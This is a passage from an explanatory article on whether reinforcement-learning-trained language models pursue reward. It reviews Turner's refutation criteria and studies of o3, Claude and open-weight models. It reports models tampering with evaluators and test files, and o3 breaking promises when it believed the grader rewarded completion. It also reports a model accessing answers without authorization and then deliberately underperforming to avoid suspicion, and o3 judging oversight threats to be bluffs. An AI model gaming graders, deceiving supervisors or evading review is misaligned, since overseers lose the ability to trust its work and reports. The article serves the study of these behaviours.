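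Most of the evidence supports this description. Training can also produce strange behaviour without any pursuit of reward. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to text about goblins and similar creatures. Rogero cites this as an example of reward hacking, but it also illustrates Turner's view, since the rewards taught the models to mention goblins but did not obviously teach them to seek reward.

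Models can learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning. Rogero mentions a system that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them, because some hospitals had more cases. The system had no reward signal, so a desire for reward can't explain the shortcut.

But Turner's description is too strong for some of METR's examples. When o3 replaced its evaluator or redefined equality, it changed the scoring process, which is more than finding an unintended solution. Doing this in training, where the evaluator's output determined the model's reward, would be tampering in the full sense. Rogero quotes reasoning in which OpenAI models considered, during training, making a verification function always return true. That would be tampering if the function belonged to the grader, and gaming if it was part of the code the model had to write.

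Tampering alone doesn't make a model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. He says that to prove his prediction wrong, a model given a clear choice would have to prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

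Claude's edits after the curriculum come closest to meeting the second requirement, because the model changed code that computed its reward, but it did so in only about 0.14 per cent of trials. o3 cheated often enough on a few tasks but not on most, and it received no reward for its scores. It also isn't clear that o3 could have solved the tasks honestly. Some were very hard, and a model that cheats because it is stuck has not chosen reward over a task it could have completed.

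The small models that graded their own answers are a more serious challenge. In Africa and Ting's experiment, Llama learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to inflate its grades, and Turner's definition doesn't require an agent to think about reward. But to meet Turner's test, Llama would have had to give up a good summary for a high grade, and it could have had both. It stopped getting better at summaries because better ones brought no extra reward.

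The agents that attacked Hugging Face said they wanted to tamper with a scorer, which gives some insight into their reasoning. Turner warns that even a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may only mean that it wants to do well, or may be repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also want reward as a means to something else. Only a model that wants reward for its own sake would contradict his prediction.

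Turner's prediction has survived so far, but partly because the standard for refuting it is so high. A model that tampered with its reward at 30 per cent of its opportunities would not refute it, nor would a model that tampered every time to stop people from retraining it, though nobody would want to deploy either one. The experiments also rarely make a model choose between doing a task honestly and using a separate way to raise its actual reward, as Turner's test requires.

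## Tests of whether models pursue the grader's approval

A model that pursues task completion and a model that pursues the grader's approval behave the same way whenever the grader is right, so correct work doesn't show which goal a model has. Cohen's agent had the same difficulty telling the box from the camera, but here people are trying to infer a model's goal from the outside.

Faulty tests give ambiguous evidence about whether a coding agent seeks its grader's approval. If a test passes only when the code gives a wrong output, and the agent writes code that gives it, the agent may want approval, or it may have taken the test as part of what the user asked for. If it writes correct code instead, it may care about the user, or it may suspect that somebody will check for cheating later. A researcher has to know what the agent believed about its grader to interpret either choice. Højmark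 and colleagues also doubt that more varied training would remove the motive to seek approval, because a model that predicts its graders correctly will score well on the new problems too.

### What a mention of reward can mean

Researchers can also look for a motive in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But Turner lists four ways to read a line such as "To get higher reward, I should do X", and these readings suggest different behaviour if the model learns that its grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

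| What the line may reflect | What the model would probably do |
|---|---|
| Loose language, with "reward" standing for doing well | What the user wants |
| Imitation of how AIs talk in text it has read | Hard to say, since the words may not affect its actions |
| A wish for reward as a means to another goal | What the grader rewards, as long as this serves the other goal |
| A wish for reward as an end | What the grader rewards |

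An experiment that changes a model's beliefs about its grader could show whether the model literally pursues reward. It would be harder to tell whether the model pursues reward as an end or as a means to something else, because in both cases it would usually do what the grader rewards.

### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often OpenAI's o3 reasoned about its graders. They looked at part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using outside knowledge to decide what a character does.

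The share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it hadn't trained on tests of this kind. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. In one test it rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also considered more varied guesses about what its environment rewarded, and it searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. Cohen's argument starts from an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward much as this model did.

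The reasoning is hard to interpret. In one test, the model answers a survey about its attitude to power and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. A late checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training) wrote that it had to choose what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". It also wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". This could mean that the model wanted reward as an end, but it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it may just have been using the words loosely. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

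Models didn't always behave worse as they reasoned more about reward. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. According to the OpenAI post, successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments, so reasoning about reward can evidently become more common even when training rewards few hacks.

Later safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

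| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% before, 58.3% after | Not given |
| A quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% before, 54.5% after | 1.7% before, 10.8% after |
| A log the model could falsify to avoid penalties | 54.9% before, 2.7% after | 95.2% before, 0.7% after |

The improvement on the log is large, but the model may have either become honest for the right reasons or learned to do what graders want without writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

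Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders that its models do not write out. Højmark and colleagues summarize the findings from the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that thinking about graders helped the model score well, although a conscientious model might also do better work by considering how people will judge it.

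The Claude Mythos Preview card describes a case that is harder to explain innocently. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It acted on a belief about its overseers, giving up some of its score to avoid suspicion. A model that simply wanted the highest score would not do this unless it expected to lose more by getting caught.

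### A hint against an instruction

The post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test that puts reward and instructions in conflict. The user asks for an even number, but a note in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards odd ones. o3 followed the note more often as its capabilities training progressed, and the late checkpoint also did so more often than the released o3.

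When the experimenters wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. It sometimes still followed the hint after the experimenters told it that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning in every such case. In some of these cases, it had persuaded itself that the threat of review was a bluff.

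The model did what the grader rewarded instead of what the user asked for, which is close to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the reward was only a line of text, and the model may have taken that line as a clue to what the developers wanted. The wording of the instructions also greatly affected how often the model followed the hint.

Commenters on the post disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that only a model close to wanting reward on the current episode would misbehave so openly, since a schemer with long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended it to act on the hint. It had also received no safety training that penalised open misbehaviour. On this view, nobody can currently tell whether such a model wants reward for its own sake.

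### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Instead of relying on hints in prompts, Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used further training to change models' beliefs about the grader. They measured reward-seeking by how much the models' behaviour changed as a result. They used "grader" to include the scorer of a test and a monitor that watches a model in use, as well as the source of reward in training.

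Suppose researchers teach a model that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Similar inferences complicated early trials. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

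The solution was to teach each model two opposing preferences at once:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers comprehensions. It writes as many again in which users prefer ordinary loops.
2. The researchers finetune one copy of the model they are studying on both sets, which means that they continue its training on this text.
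3. They finetune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The documents describe what people and graders prefer, and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so a model can't simply copy the behaviour from them. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy shows feature $f$ after learning that the grader $G$ wants it and the opposing party $D$ doesn't. The gap between the copies is

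$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers usually compare log-odds instead of raw rates, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further in that direction.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained each version to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'.

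The method was less successful with the version trained to please users. On three of the four kinds of coding task, it slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that this training moved it towards users on all four kinds of task. The method is therefore better at detecting whether a model has changed than at showing which side it ultimately favours.

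### How o3 changed during training

The researchers applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, all without safety training. They tested three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program stop. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. Three styles, six pairs and two directions required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

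Across 14 kinds of coding task, o3 sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. For each pair that included the grader, the estimated probability that the average gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints rounded to 1.000. For the other three pairs, the probabilities were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, and the gaps changed comparatively little.

Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the model had moved towards the grader and away from users was only 0.171, so it had more likely moved the other way. These probabilities account for the limited number of answers from each model, but not for chance differences between finetuning runs, because each setting had only one run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 percentage points of each other. But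 any two of those runs shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so fully independent runs might differ more.

The Broken Promises task tests honesty. A model needs a certain tool to finish its work, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

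| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion raised the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards broken promises as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its grade usually depended on passing the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

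Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The copy that came to believe the grader rewarded honesty changed more, and mostly kept its promise. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading the documents, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the late checkpoint's honesty again depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

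### Models that had learned to hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reward on coding problems. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader grew in both.

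| Model | Before learning to hack | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing test files doesn't explain the change. Training the models to exploit one kind of grader seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster, which is consistent with its larger increase.

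But following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the grader. The researchers gave the finetuned models a coding task with an impossible test and let them edit the test file. The gpt-oss-120b hacker, which had the largest measured response to grader beliefs, edited the file in about 2 per cent of runs, the same as the ordinary gpt-oss-120b after similar finetuning. It passed the impossible test more often than the ordinary model, in 39 per cent of runs against 16, mainly by writing a special case into its solution. The Kimi hacker, whose response to grader beliefs was much smaller, edited the file in 13 per cent of runs, while the ordinary Kimi never did.

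### Other explanations for the results

The late o3 checkpoint may simply have made better use of the documents. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, but the late one mentioned the documents more often while working. To test this explanation, the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still appeared to grow. This check is weaker than it sounds, however, because on the ten tasks added to the original four, it left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers.

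They also found a rising gap when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they used raw rates instead of log-odds. They didn't test whether o3 had come to favour anything closely related to programming. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would help test this, because the guide is at least as closely tied to code but gives no reward.

A model that suspected the documents were fake might also hide its real preferences. The researchers searched about 80,000 samples for such suspicions and found one, from a model trained to hack. The search can't rule out suspicions that models never wrote down. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. So if the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they wouldn't know whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the method had failed.

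A simpler version of the experiment gave a different result. The researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, and both the early and late checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more. When the conflict was in the user's message, the late checkpoint's gap was larger than the early one's if the grader opposed users (69 points against 56), but about the same if the grader opposed the leadership (48 against 50).

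A small change can reverse the results of the prompt version, as it did with GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that has had safety training. The model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points, but when the researchers added a short label suggesting a hidden task, the gaps became −9 and −5. In some transcripts the model wrote that the conflict might be a trap. This supports the researchers' decision to keep the conflict out of the prompt.

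However, they judged the prompt version partly on the fact that it didn't show an increase they already expected. If reward-seeking hadn't increased, the prompt version would be right and the documents misleading. They think this is less likely because o3 reasoned more and more about being tested, and a stated conflict is something it can recognize as a test. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which could have weakened its response to anything in a prompt.

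The main result comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers didn't apply the document method to the o3 that OpenAI released. The nearest case is the ordinary, downloadable gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader by 33 points. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, because both would have equal reason to follow the grader.

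### Learning to predict the grader before hacking it

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what models learn before they start to hack. They trained seven models on programming-contest problems, with reward based on an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a file that changes how the tests run. To measure whether the programs worked, the researchers ran a complete set of tests that was kept out of training.

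At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model whether a given program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. In the main experiment, the model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at finding exploits. All three abilities improved before hacking became frequent. By the end of training, the programs' pass rate was 86% on the incomplete tests and 12% on the complete ones.

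In one example, a sorting problem, the model sorted the list honestly at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and thought this was a correct solution. By step 140 it still returned such an object but no longer thought it was correct, writing, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The model formed the habit before it understood that it was cheating, which is how Turner expects reward to work on an agent that doesn't start out wanting it. But the final answer also shows the model knowingly choosing to pass the tests rather than do the task.

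When Beigi and colleagues switched to rewarding truly correct programs, open hacking declined, but the model could still explain how to exploit the old tests. It quickly resumed hacking when they restored the old reward. Suppressing the internal activity linked to the three abilities reduced hacking and left most of the model's coding skill intact. A model can therefore behave well under a good grader while understanding in detail how to fool a bad one. But Beigi and colleagues measured an ability, which a model could also use to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user.

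### Turner's conditions for being wrong

To refute Turner's prediction, a single trained system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks, have learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

The coding-style results don't meet the condition about choosing reward over the task, because a program with single quotation marks completes the task just as well as one with double. The 87 per cent rate of broken promises doesn't meet it either, because the model that broke its promise was finishing its task. The other copy comes closer, because when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the work done, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, which in this test generally meant leaving the work unfinished. But it may have cared about honesty as well as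 reward, and two tests of honesty are not a diverse set of tasks. The even-number test offers a clearer choice, but only between an instruction and a line of text about reward.

The o3 checkpoints come closer to meeting the training condition. They had gone through a real company's reinforcement learning, and their grader-following increased during it. The later finetuning complicates this a little, but it taught the models only what graders reward, not that they should pursue it. Redwood's hackers and the models that Beigi and colleagues trained also learned from reward, though on problems whose tests they could exploit.

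The models that edited test files provide the best evidence on attempts to influence the reward signal, because editing a test file changes the process that determines the reward. Nobody has shown that these models would give up a task they could do honestly in order to edit the tests. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints looked for grading scripts in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. Reading a grading script can help a model game it, but doesn't change how the script assigns scores.

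Turner's prediction still stands, since no single system has met all three conditions. He has also made a stricter prediction, that such behaviour won't arise from reinforcement learning alone. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the model wasn't just acting out what it had read about misbehaving AIs, which none of these experiments did. One way would be to find the same result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI.

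His looser expectation, that reward would be only a weak motive among others, seems less well supported. In the honesty tests, the late o3 checkpoint's belief about its grader outweighed what it had learned about its developers' wishes. The checkpoint could have been seeking the grader's approval as a means to some other goal, but a motive with such a large effect on behaviour isn't weak in practice.

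Cohen's forecast concerns agents that plan far ahead and are capable enough to take control of their reward, and none of these models is clearly such an agent. The results do counter one possible objection to the forecast, that training with reward leaves a model with no use for beliefs about where reward comes from, because the late o3 checkpoint used such beliefs to decide whether to keep a promise. Researchers could use the document method to test whether a similar model would also use them to decide whether to tamper. They could teach one copy that editing a certain file raises its reward and another that the edit does nothing, then give both an ordinary task and access to the file.
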